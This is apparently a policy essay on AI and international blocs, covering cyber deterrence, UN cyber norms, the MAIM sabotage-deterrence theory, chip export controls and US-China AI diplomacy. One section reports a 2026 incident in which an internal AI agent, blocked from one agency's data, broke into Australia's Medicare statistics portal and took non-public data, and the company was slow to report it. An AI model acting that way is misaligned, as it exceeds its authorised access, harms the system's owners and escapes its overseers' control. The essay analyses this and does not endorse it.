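A state can parade a missile or test a warhead without losing the weapon's design. A cyber weapon often depends on a flaw that the target will repair if the owner reveals it. Stuxnet used several previously unknown flaws in Windows, which Microsoft patched after researchers found the worm.

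Secrecy about digital capabilities makes it harder for states to reach a deal because it narrows the range of concessions both sides would accept. Suppose state A knows that it can do damage worth 30 to B's networks and asks for a concession worth 20 in return for restraint. B believes that A can do damage worth only 10, so it refuses to concede more than that. A cannot correct B's estimate without revealing the flaw it would exploit. Allies also struggle to judge a promise of digital protection, so they may ask for something they can see, such as joint exercises, shared operations or a public declaration of loyalty. These visible commitments tend to tighten blocs.

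A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, leaving a nuclear power almost no time to consult its allies. A cyberattack can take effect in seconds, but its victims usually have weeks to decide on a response. That delay makes a bloc less unified, because its members have time to disagree, and it leaves time for mediation. Governments would lose this advantage if they let automated systems retaliate within seconds. Allies would then have to agree on the rules of retaliation in advance and accept the consequences, much as the powers of 1914 were bound by their mobilisation timetables.

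### An American company's agent in an Australian portal

Governments own nuclear weapons, but companies run most digital infrastructure and train most frontier AI. The 2026 breach of the Australian health data portal showed how much this difference matters, because the harm was accidental and the company knew about it long before either government could have acted.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of messages that the government gave to parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent broke into the statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence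 that the agent had accessed patient records or kept a way back in.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's cyber team sees the email | 84 |
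| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI sent its warning to the agency's inbox for public tip-offs. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay and the use of this inbox. The company attributed the delay between discovery and notification to validating and investigating the facts. On 28 September, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for the unauthorised access and the company's response.

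Australia got no early warning despite its alliance with Washington, and its own agencies accounted for the last nine days of delay. They first rated the incident as low-impact, and their security staff spent several days checking that the flaw was real.

Attribution was easy only because OpenAI admitted what its agent had done. If the company had said nothing and Australian investigators had traced the traffic to servers in a third country, they might have suspected a foreign intelligence service. They would have found it even harder to accept the traffic as an accident if it had come from a Chinese laboratory's agent. No threat of retaliation could have directly deterred the agent, since nobody at OpenAI had decided to attack Australia. A threat of fines or criminal charges might have made the company supervise its agents better or report sooner. Australia set up a taskforce to investigate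 the incident, including whether anyone had broken the law.

Private control of AI loosens blocs because companies have customers, servers and incidents on both sides. It also limits what governments can promise each other. Washington cannot credibly promise to report every serious incident within three days if its own companies take 83 days to tell the victim. That delay supports Paul Triolo's point that a US-Chinese incident channel requires domestic reporting duties first. But accidents may widen the range of notification rules both sides would accept, because a government can admit to an accident involving a company's agent more easily than to an attack.

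### An attack on an ally's port

These differences matter most when they occur together. In a hypothetical crisis, state A's navy uses a port in an allied state, C. State B wants the navy to leave, and A and B are also negotiating a rule for testing frontier AI.

Suppose first that B threatens to fire a nuclear missile at the port. Everyone knows who is making the threat and what carrying it out would do. A has promised to retaliate for an attack on C, which could lead to the destruction of A's own cities. Nearly any settlement is better for A and B than that. Their leaders might agree between themselves that B will withdraw missiles from the area and that some of A's ships will leave after a delay. C might learn of the terms last, as Turkey and Cuba did in 1962. C would then doubt A's protection and ask for proof of it. A could respond by sending more troops or dropping the AI talks, and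 C's government might well prefer both.

Suppose instead that the port's cranes stop working and its power fails. C's engineers spend two days looking for a fault before they find malicious software. The port's operator uses an American cloud provider, which has most of the useful records. After three weeks, A's intelligence agencies think there is a 70 percent chance that B is responsible. A criminal group could also have done it.

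A must decide whether to punish B. Suppose that punishing B is worth 10 to A if B is guilty and costs A 30 if it is innocent. With a probability *p* that B is guilty, the expected value is

10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 30.

If A loses nothing by waiting, it should act only when *p* is above 75 percent, so at 70 percent it waits. But if waiting makes C doubt the alliance, and A loses 4 as a result, A should act whenever *p* is above 65 percent. At 70 percent, A now punishes B because C is anxious, even though the evidence is no stronger. If B is innocent, it will see an unprovoked attack and probably leave the AI talks. In this case, the alliance has narrowed the range.

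The same uncertainty can have the opposite result. If C sells much of its output to B, it may prefer to call the failure a technical fault until more is known. A can use the time to send repair crews, ask B privately for an explanation and carry on with the testing talks. B can stop the attack without admitting to it. This outcome is more likely when C has other sources of security and the damage is easy to repair. It would be hard to sustain if the attack killed people or a newspaper published A's intelligence estimate.

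Leaders have a stronger reason to settle in the nuclear crisis and more ways to avoid a confrontation in the digital one. Neither crisis necessarily leads to a safety standard. But in the digital crisis, A and B could both use an agreed procedure for sharing records. If B were innocent, this would help it clear itself before A acted.

### Cyber norms at the United Nations

States have tried to write such procedures at the UN since Russia put information security on the General Assembly's agenda in 1998. Groups of government experts did most of the early work. In 2015 a group of 20 experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed on eleven voluntary norms. Two of them are that states should not damage critical infrastructure that serves the public and should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for wrongful cyber operations.

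The next group, of 25 experts, failed to agree on a report in June 2017. The United States wanted the text to explain how existing international law would apply to cyber operations, including the rights of self-defence and countermeasures. Cuba objected that this would legitimise military action in cyberspace, and Russia and China had similar concerns. The experts had agreed on what states should not attack, but not on what a victim could do in response, which deterrence depends on.

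The process split in December 2018, when the General Assembly approved both an American proposal for another small expert group, by 138 votes to 12, and a Russian proposal for a working group open to every state, by 119 votes to 46. The UN has 193 members, so at least 64 of them must have voted for both proposals instead of siding with one power.

Both groups reached consensus in 2021 and reaffirmed the 2015 norms. The United States and Russia then sponsored a joint resolution to continue the talks in the open group. In July 2025, more than three years after Russia invaded Ukraine, the group's members agreed to create a permanent forum.

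The norms had little visible effect on some serious attacks. In December 2015, months after the experts finished their report, hackers cut electricity to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States and the United Kingdom later blamed Russian military intelligence. Despite their rivalry, the blocs have kept a set of voluntary rules, regular meetings and, since 2024, a directory of government contacts for cyber incidents. This supports the view that rival blocs can agree on shared terms and communication. It gives much less support to hopes for limits, since the UN process has no inspectors or penalties.

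### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a closer digital counterpart to nuclear deterrence. They argue that if one state could use far superior AI to dominate the rest, its rivals would have a strong incentive to stop the project before it succeeded. The rivals could use insiders, cyberattacks on the computers or their power supply, or, at the extreme, missiles aimed at data centres. If every leading state knows that its rivals can do this, none has much reason to seek dominance, because the attempt is likely to fail. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction.

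MAIM is an argument about incentives, and it can hold even if no government announces it as a policy. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives payoffs that help show how it would work, although the paper rejects the idea that states are bound to race. It treats only the order of the numbers as important. If neither of two states races to build AI that outperforms people at every intellectual task, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other side does.

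Now suppose that a state that refrains from racing can sabotage one that does, and that a sabotaged racer gets 1. If *s* is the chance that sabotage succeeds, racing alone is worth

4(1 − *s*) + *s* = 4 − 3*s*.

Restraint is worth 3, so it beats racing alone once *s* is above one third. Suppose the rival has a 60 percent chance of detecting the project in time and a 50 percent chance of disabling it if it does. Then *s* is 30 percent, and racing alone is worth 3.1, slightly more than restraint. If better monitoring raises the chance of detection to 80 percent, *s* rises to 40 percent and racing alone is worth 2.8, less than restraint.

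Mistakes can undo this advantage. If a state that holds back has a 10 percent chance of suffering sabotage anyway, and sabotage would lower its payoff by 2, restraint is also worth only 2.8. A deterrent threat therefore needs a believable promise to leave the other side alone if it complies. To keep that promise, rivals must be able to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one.

The most serious practical difficulty with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is that rival AI projects are hard to monitor. Unlike a missile silo, a data centre can train a frontier model one month and serve customers the next. A crucial improvement may be a few lines of code that satellites cannot detect. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes making projects more transparent, having states explain in advance which actions would provoke which response, and building data centres away from cities. These measures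 would help, but the first two need cooperation between the states that are threatening each other.

Escalation is another common objection. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the risks of racing, and consider it especially plausible if a state cannot convince its rivals that it won't use advanced AI to dominate them. They also criticise MAIM because it would have to rely on threats of missile attack if AI projects became resistant to cyberattack. A strike on a data centre could start the war that deterrence was meant to prevent. Still, they accept that carefully designed deterrence might be better than racing.

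*Superintelligence Strategy* replies that describing this dynamic is not a call to attack anyone's facilities, just as analysing mutual assured destruction was not a call for nuclear war. It adds that MAIM, if carefully maintained, could discourage dangerous projects and prevent escalation. The reply answers the charge of warmongering well but is less convincing on stability, because rivals in a hurry may not maintain MAIM carefully. It is also unclear how far the description applies today, since the paper's abstract presents MAIM as the situation AI superpowers are already in, while the reply to critics says the dynamic may soon exist.

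MAIM also conflicts with a proposal in Hatz's survey of nuclear analogies. Baum and colleagues (2022) suggested that rival AI powers could coexist if they threatened retaliation for attacks on essential AI infrastructure. This threat would protect data centres, whereas MAIM requires them to remain vulnerable. If a government promised to treat any attack on its data centres as an act of war, it would weaken the threat that is supposed to restrain its own AI projects.

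If mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) works, it makes the leading states less dependent on allies, because each can threaten the other's projects directly. It also widens the range of inspection and reporting standards that both sides would accept, since both would gain from fewer false alarms. But a government that thinks it can easily sabotage a rival and deny it may prefer sabotage to a standard that binds both. The range then stays narrow, and secrecy makes this failure hard to notice.

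### Allies that host data centres

The theory is mainly about superpowers, but American companies also build large data centres abroad. A facility in Abu Dhabi or Malaysia could train or run a model that Beijing considered dangerous. The host country would then share the risk of sabotage without controlling the project.

The host might be a more tempting target than the leader. Suppose sabotage has a 90 percent chance of provoking retaliation if the facility is in the United States and a 40 percent chance if it is in a partner state, and that retaliation would do the saboteur 100 units of harm. The expected harm is 90 units for sabotage in the United States and 40 for sabotage in the partner state. A saboteur that could do the same damage to the project in either place would choose the partner.

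A host country can respond by asking the United States for explicit protection, which would tighten the bloc and bring back the problem of extended deterrence. It can also refuse to host the largest training projects while accepting computers that serve ordinary users, or it can let inspectors from both sides confirm what the facility does. Inspection would loosen the bloc and widen the bargaining range if Washington allowed it and the inspectors could protect the company's secrets.

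A large country can put a data centre in a desert, as *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends, but Singapore has no site far from its people. A host country that worries about physical attack therefore has more reason than the leading states to want a rule against such attacks, and might support a standard that both Washington and Beijing find inconvenient.

### Chip controls as coercion

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Withholding chips avoids several weaknesses of cyber threats. The target knows who is withholding them, can see the harm, and knows that the other side can resume sales. A seller can also repeat the threat without revealing a secret software flaw, although each use encourages the buyer to develop its own supply.

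China can do the same with minerals. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, soon after Washington had extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of companies already under them. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, each side suspended its new measure for a year. Threats to withhold supplies had produced a deal between the blocs, but the deal was about those threats, and neither side accepted a safety rule in return.

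A rule that the US Department of Commerce issued on 16 November 2026 goes further by covering data centres in third countries. It aims to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power that they cannot buy as chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that sellers now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that gives a Chinese-owned customer more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips that a foreign data centre has already installed, if it later starts serving such a customer.

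Sellers also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the US. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for pre-approved entities, and notes that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify for one of the rule's two trusted categories.

Singapore, the Emirates and Israel had all signed the San Francisco Declaration the day before. Singapore faces the same new licence requirement as Indonesia, a founding member of the rival organisation WAICO, so membership of Pax Silica gave Singapore no visible advantage over Indonesia. Within Singapore, the requirement applies to local cloud companies but not to their American competitors.

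The rule still pushes governments and companies towards Washington. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department could impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, by Okun and Viterale, quotes Greg Poling of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, who describes the message to companies as a choice between American chips and Chinese customers. It also warns that China could retaliate. In May 2025 China's commerce ministry said that companies which carried out American restrictions on Huawei chips might break Chinese law. A data centre that serves both markets could then be unable to obey both governments.

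Singapore's ministries said they were studying the rule and looking for ways to keep "trusted access" for local companies, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, on the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help American officials check how companies use chips in Singapore, and that Malaysia's trade minister told data centres to comply. Neither government has a cheap substitute for American chips, so both have good reason to cooperate, which makes their ties to the United States rigid even without a defence pact or a clause in a founding text.

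The effect on the bargaining range depends on what Washington would accept in exchange. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen, so American officials could have used it as leverage. But the licence requirement for data centres depends on who owns the customer, so a Chinese company cannot escape it by passing a safety test or reporting incidents promptly. The rule may therefore bind Washington's partners more tightly, but it gives Beijing no added reason to accept a safety standard.

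Washington could offer licences for a limited amount of computing power to companies that accept outside testing and report serious incidents. Singapore's offer of checks suggests that a third country could confirm where the chips are and who uses them. Chinese officials would probably resist American inspectors, and American critics would object to any additional computing power for China. Both governments would find it easier to accept the same checks, carried out by the host country, than a unilateral demand from the other.

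## Have AI negotiations since 2023 split along bloc lines?

Since 2023, governments negotiating over AI have seldom divided into an American camp and a Chinese one. In Paris in 2025 and at the UN in 2026, the United States disagreed with most of its allies, while China sided with those allies. Trump and Xi still discussed AI safety when they met in Shenzhen, even though the new American chip rule took effect that day.

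In the table below, a split follows bloc lines if the United States and most of its partners are on one side and China is on the other. Pax Silica and WAICO did not exist for most of this period, so the earlier rows group countries by older alliances.

| Venue | Date | US position | Chinese position | Result | Split on bloc lines? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI summit, The Hague | February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Call to action by about 60 states | No |
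| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU | No |
| UN resolutions on civilian AI | March and July 2024 | Led one, co-sponsored the other | Led one, co-sponsored the other | Both passed without a vote | No |
| AI summit, Seoul | May 2024 | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Statement by 27 countries and the EU | Partly |
| Military AI summit, Seoul | September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Non-binding declaration | Partly |
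| Biden and Xi, Lima | November 2024 | Agreed | Agreed | Humans to control nuclear decisions | No |
| Network of AI safety institutes | November 2024 | Hosted the first meeting | Not a member | Joint tests | Yes |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | February 2025 | Refused | Signed | Statement by about 60 signatories | No |
| Military AI summit, A Coruña | February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | 35 of 85 countries signed | No |
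| UN vote on the scientific panel | February 2026 | Against | For | 117 votes to 2 | No |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Voluntary declaration | No |
| UN dialogue, Geneva | July 2026 | Rejects global governance of AI | Supports a central UN role | Discussion, no binding rules | No vote to judge by |
| Trump and Xi | May to November 2026 | Agreed | Agreed | Dialogue and incident channel | No |

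Only three rows in the table show anything like a bloc split, and all three date from 2024, before Pax Silica or WAICO existed. But governments can also divide by building separate organisations, as they did with these two, and a list of signatures doesn't show that.

### From Bletchley to Lima

At the Bletchley summit, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU recognised in a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The next day, a smaller group of governments agreed with leading companies to support tests of new models before release, but this group consisted mostly of American partners and did not include China.

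Much the same happened in Seoul in May 2024, when China attended the ministers' session but did not sign their statement. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, did join 15 other companies in promising to publish plans for managing severe risks.

Six months later the United States hosted the first meeting of a network of government AI safety institutes. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and at least seven of them now belong to Pax Silica. Members have run joint tests to see whether evaluators in different countries get the same results from the same model. China presented its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. This is the clearest split since 2023, and it involves the work closest to writing a safety standard. Pax Silica came a year after the network,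 so it cannot have caused the split. Security is a more likely reason, since evaluators learn how to make a model misbehave and governments are reluctant to share that knowledge with a rival.

The United States and China supported each other's AI resolutions at the UN in 2024. In March, China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Both resolutions were broad and non-binding.

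Votes on military AI have followed bloc lines less closely. In December 2023 the General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The United States voted for it, India and Russia voted against it, and China, Israel and the United Arab Emirates abstained. India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates later joined Pax Silica. By the end of 2025 the United States had changed sides and voted with Russia against a similar resolution.

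China's behaviour in late 2024 is harder to explain. It did not join the Seoul declaration in September. But when Xi met President Biden in Lima in November, he accepted almost the same principle of human control over nuclear decisions that the declaration contained, and both governments included it in their written accounts. China may have objected to another part of the Seoul text, which covered much else. It may also have preferred to make this promise directly to Washington rather than in a document that American allies had helped draft. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* notes that little further cooperation followed until 2026.

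### The United States and its allies

The American position changed after Donald Trump returned to office. In February 2025, three weeks after his inauguration, the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation. The United Kingdom also refused, complaining that the text was too vague on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

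Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed the statement alongside China. These six make up two thirds of the partners that signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States 21 months later. They evidently saw no conflict between signing an AI statement with China and working with the United States on supply chains.

Three events in February 2026 showed that the American position depended little on China's. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration, but the United States and China did not. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but feared restricting themselves more than their adversaries did. This worry about relative gains kept both countries from signing.

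A week later the General Assembly approved the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. American allies in Europe and Asia voted with China and Russia. Ukraine, which objected to a Russian expert on the list, abstained, as did Tunisia. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote, and some may have stayed away to avoid offending Washington. Even so, two months after founding Pax Silica, the United States could not get its main partners to vote with it.

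The United States and China then both endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that 88 countries and international organisations supported. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the same summit that Washington totally rejected global governance of AI. The declaration was voluntary and mostly about sharing the benefits of AI, so endorsing it committed the United States to very little. Washington seems to have cared more about what a text required than about who else was signing it.

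China presents itself as a supporter of the UN in these debates, and it backed the Geneva dialogue that opened in July. That support commits China to little, because the dialogue cannot bind anyone.

### The summits in Beijing and Washington

While they disagreed about the UN, the two governments began to negotiate directly. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent announced this, and Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed it the following week.

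Bessent also promised a "protocol" intended mainly to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. In TAG24's account, Guo confirmed the dialogue but not the protocol. Cyberattacks were already a concern because Anthropic had recently withheld its Mythos model from the public to keep hackers from exploiting it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested that the talks would go better if the two governments discussed high-end chips in separate meetings.

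After Xi visited Washington in September, both governments published written accounts, which ChinaTechNews.com quotes in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The accounts are almost identical on the main points. According to both, the two countries had established a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits and had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The US promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and China "in November 2026".

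The US and China differed on what to call the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed on "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but the ministry's own account of the dialogue kept the term "AI". The difference is mostly in vocabulary, but a shared list of risk terms will be awkward to write if the two governments dispute its title.

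The Chinese account also said the two sides would sign a memorandum on communication between their militaries in a crisis. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said that China wanted to stop American progress and that a country in the lead does not "open it up" to others. He put the American lead at a year or a year and a half, and said some people put it at two.

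Neither government published a rule for what counts as an incident, and experts who spoke to VOA defined it differently. Paul Triolo expected a notification when an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expected the channel to be used for serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. If the breach of the Australian health portal had happened in China, it would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks and thought anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

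Bessent gave more detail on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American non-profit. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he said the governments were establishing a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This is the closest either side has come to proposing shared work on a safety standard, though exchanging practices would leave each country free to keep its own.

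### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent told CNBC the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), was more general. It said Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, which could apply to civilian as well as military AI.

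Bessent's own wording varied too. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reproduces remarks in which he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". An agreement on any military decision would cover a drone that selects a single truck as its target, but an agreement on major actions might not. He also didn't explain what human involvement means. An officer who approves a long list of targets in a few seconds is involved in a sense. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions belong to humans.

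The understanding that Bessent described would cover far more than the 2024 Lima statement, which both governments put in writing but which covered only nuclear weapons. So far, only one side has claimed the broader understanding in those terms. It would also have to coexist with American plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, announced in September by Pete Hegseth, the head of the US defence department.

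Trump himself described a further agreement. He told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), from the aggregator BigGo Finance. Back in Washington, he spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". The Chinese foreign ministry's account included Trump's call for cooperation but no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

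| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | White House, in writing | State Council, in writing |
| Channel for AI incidents | White House, in writing | State Council, in writing |
| Protocol on non-state groups | Bessent, in May | Guo confirmed only the dialogue |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent expects it | No matching statement reported |
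| Humans in military decisions | Bessent, on television | Xi's general call for human control |
| Minimum guardrails | Trump, in interviews | No specific mechanism |

Only the first two rows list commitments that both governments have published. The others may be real, but a Chinese official could deny or reinterpret any of them without contradicting a document.

In the same week, Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because his administration rejects rules from the UN and other large bodies but is more willing to discuss light rules with the one government it regards as a serious competitor.

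It is unclear whether the promised dialogue has met as a working group. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* took the phrase "next exchange" to mean the leaders' meeting in November. If that reading is correct, both governments kept their promise without specialists having to compare any tests.

### Four days after the San Francisco Declaration

The San Francisco Declaration and the Shenzhen meeting give different impressions of American policy. On 15 November the United States and nine others described themselves as "aligned partners" and called for coordinated efforts against economic coercion and "non-market policies and practices", according to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). American officials usually use the phrase "non-market policies and practices" about Chinese subsidies. Four days later, in Shenzhen, the American president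 discussed guardrails with Xi.

The Shenzhen summit is weak evidence that tighter blocs don't quickly shut down talks between their leaders. It went ahead, and Trump claimed more agreement on AI afterward than he had in September. But the summit had been scheduled for months, and four days is too short for a partner's objections to change much. The declaration also concerned supply chains, so partners had no commitments in it to defend against a deal on military AI or incident reports.

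On 25 November, the Chinese government newspaper Science and Technology Daily accused the declaration's signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and of politicising and blockading the AI supply chain (*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, 2026). Beijing can apparently criticise the coalition while still talking to the country that leads it.

### Kazakhstan's two memberships

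The coalitions' texts contain few duties and no ban on dual membership, but Washington has considered a ban. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft letter from the US State Department to the 35 signatories of its June statement on AI opportunity. In the draft, the department wrote that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. The draft did not mention China, but an American official told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways". Business Today's *Can’t have both* reports that the State Department declined to comment and that it was unclear when the letter would go out or whether its wording would change.

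Kazakhstan was the obvious target for expulsion from the US-led coalition. Its AI minister signed the *Pax Silica Declaration* in Washington three weeks before the country signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that Kazakhstan needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules. Kazakhstan makes little of that technology itself, but it has critical minerals that Washington wants, so expelling it would hurt the coalition as well.

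Kazakhstan was still the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories in WAICO when RUSI published its article on 22 October, two months after the draft became public. Its continued membership of both suggests the warning was either unsent or not yet enforced. If Pax Silica's 25 members and WAICO's 38 had joined at random from the UN's 193 states, about five countries would be in both. Part of the gap between one and five comes from what the coalitions offer, since chipmaking countries have more to gain from Pax Silica, and developing countries from WAICO, which promises them AI capacity.

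Singapore may have been pressured too. According to an AI-generated summary of a Caixin Global commentary, the Trump administration assured Singapore in May that joining Pax Silica did not require it to choose between the two powers, then told it to choose in an August letter. Reuters had described only an undated draft letter, so the claim that Singapore received one needs better evidence. If Singapore did receive the letter, a founding member's obligations changed without any change to the text it had signed.

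According to the commentary, such a choice probably can't be enforced for software. Officials can count chips as they pass through ports, but companies in Singapore can download Chinese models with public weights. A ban on dual membership could therefore do more to stop a government from attending a WAICO meeting on standards than to stop its companies from using Chinese AI. That would hurt safety cooperation, because the coalition would lose a go-between without keeping the models out.

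The reported warning is the best sign that Washington wants Pax Silica to be more rigid, but Kazakhstan's position suggests that Washington has not yet achieved this.

### Elections, incidents and trade

The change of government in Washington explains more of the changes since 2023 than blocs do. The Biden administration signed the declarations at Bletchley and Seoul and built the network of safety institutes. The Trump administration refused to sign the Paris statement, opposed the UN panel and stayed out of the A Coruña declaration. Its refusal in Paris came ten months before Pax Silica existed. If a bloc had produced the refusal, its other members should have refused too, but most of them signed.

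This explanation is incomplete, because China's choices also varied while Xi remained in power. China endorsed the military AI declaration in The Hague in 2023 and rejected the next two. Trump's election can't explain the rejection in Seoul in September 2024, because it came two months before he won.

The incidents of summer 2026 could explain some of the new cooperation. An agreement to warn each other about runaway agents was an obvious response to the July attack on Hugging Face, which is the kind of event Triolo proposed as a trigger. But Trump and Xi had already agreed on a dialogue in May, before the attack and before OpenAI's agent entered the Australian portal. The incidents therefore better explain why the September agreement included an incident channel than why the two governments were talking at all. Mythos, which had alarmed officials in the spring, may have done more to start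 the talks.

Trade also mattered. At the September summit, the two governments extended a tariff truce by two months, into January 2027, and both wanted to show that relations were stable. Announcing a dialogue on AI was an easy way to do so. Mint described the understanding on AI as part of this wider effort. If that was its main purpose, officials may lose interest once tariffs rise again.

These explanations can all apply at once. An administration that dislikes multilateral rules, wants a trade deal and has just seen an American agent attack an American company would plausibly agree to a short bilateral text on incidents, with or without coalitions. Isolating the effect of the blocs would require a case in which Washington or Beijing favoured a proposal and then dropped it after hearing from a partner. No such case has become public.

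### How the three views fare

This record lacks much of the evidence we would expect if blocs reduced agreement. Partners of the United States voted against it at the UN, and no leader is known to have abandoned an AI deal for an ally's sake. Trump's remarks about his country's lead show a fear of relative gains, but they concern China rather than China's partners, so they may show only that the two states are rivals. The view that blocs reduce agreement fits better for go-betweens, since a state that wanted to carry a testing proposal between the coalitions would now have to consider whether its place in both was safe.

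American promises on AI have also become vaguer in one respect, since the 2024 promise was a written sentence and the 2026 one was made by Bessent in a television interview. Relations were improving over that period, so worse relations cannot explain the change. Tighter blocs might explain it, but so might the president's habit of making policy in interviews.

The view that strong coalitions make agreement possible has not really been tested, because nobody has offered China access to anything in exchange for a safety standard. Bessent told CNBC that the competition and the understanding on military AI were "very different" matters. Access may also be losing value as an incentive. Bessent said that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they can buy under licence, because they were building their own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed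 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the club model's terms, *v* had fallen and *a* had risen.

Direct bargaining between rivals best fits the events of 2026 so far. The agreements were short and dealt with notification before limits, and partners had no visible part in drafting them. The talks also continued through a dispute over chips. Contrary to one expectation, the leaders discussed guardrails before anyone had defined them. All the commitments they have published so far are easy to keep. Neither government has yet had to report an embarrassing incident to the other or told a company to change a model because of the agreements.

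The role of middle powers is harder to see in the diplomatic record. France and India each got China to sign a declaration, and India got the United States to sign as well. Both declarations contained only principles, as Britain's had at Bletchley. The institutes that test AI models have continued to work without China.

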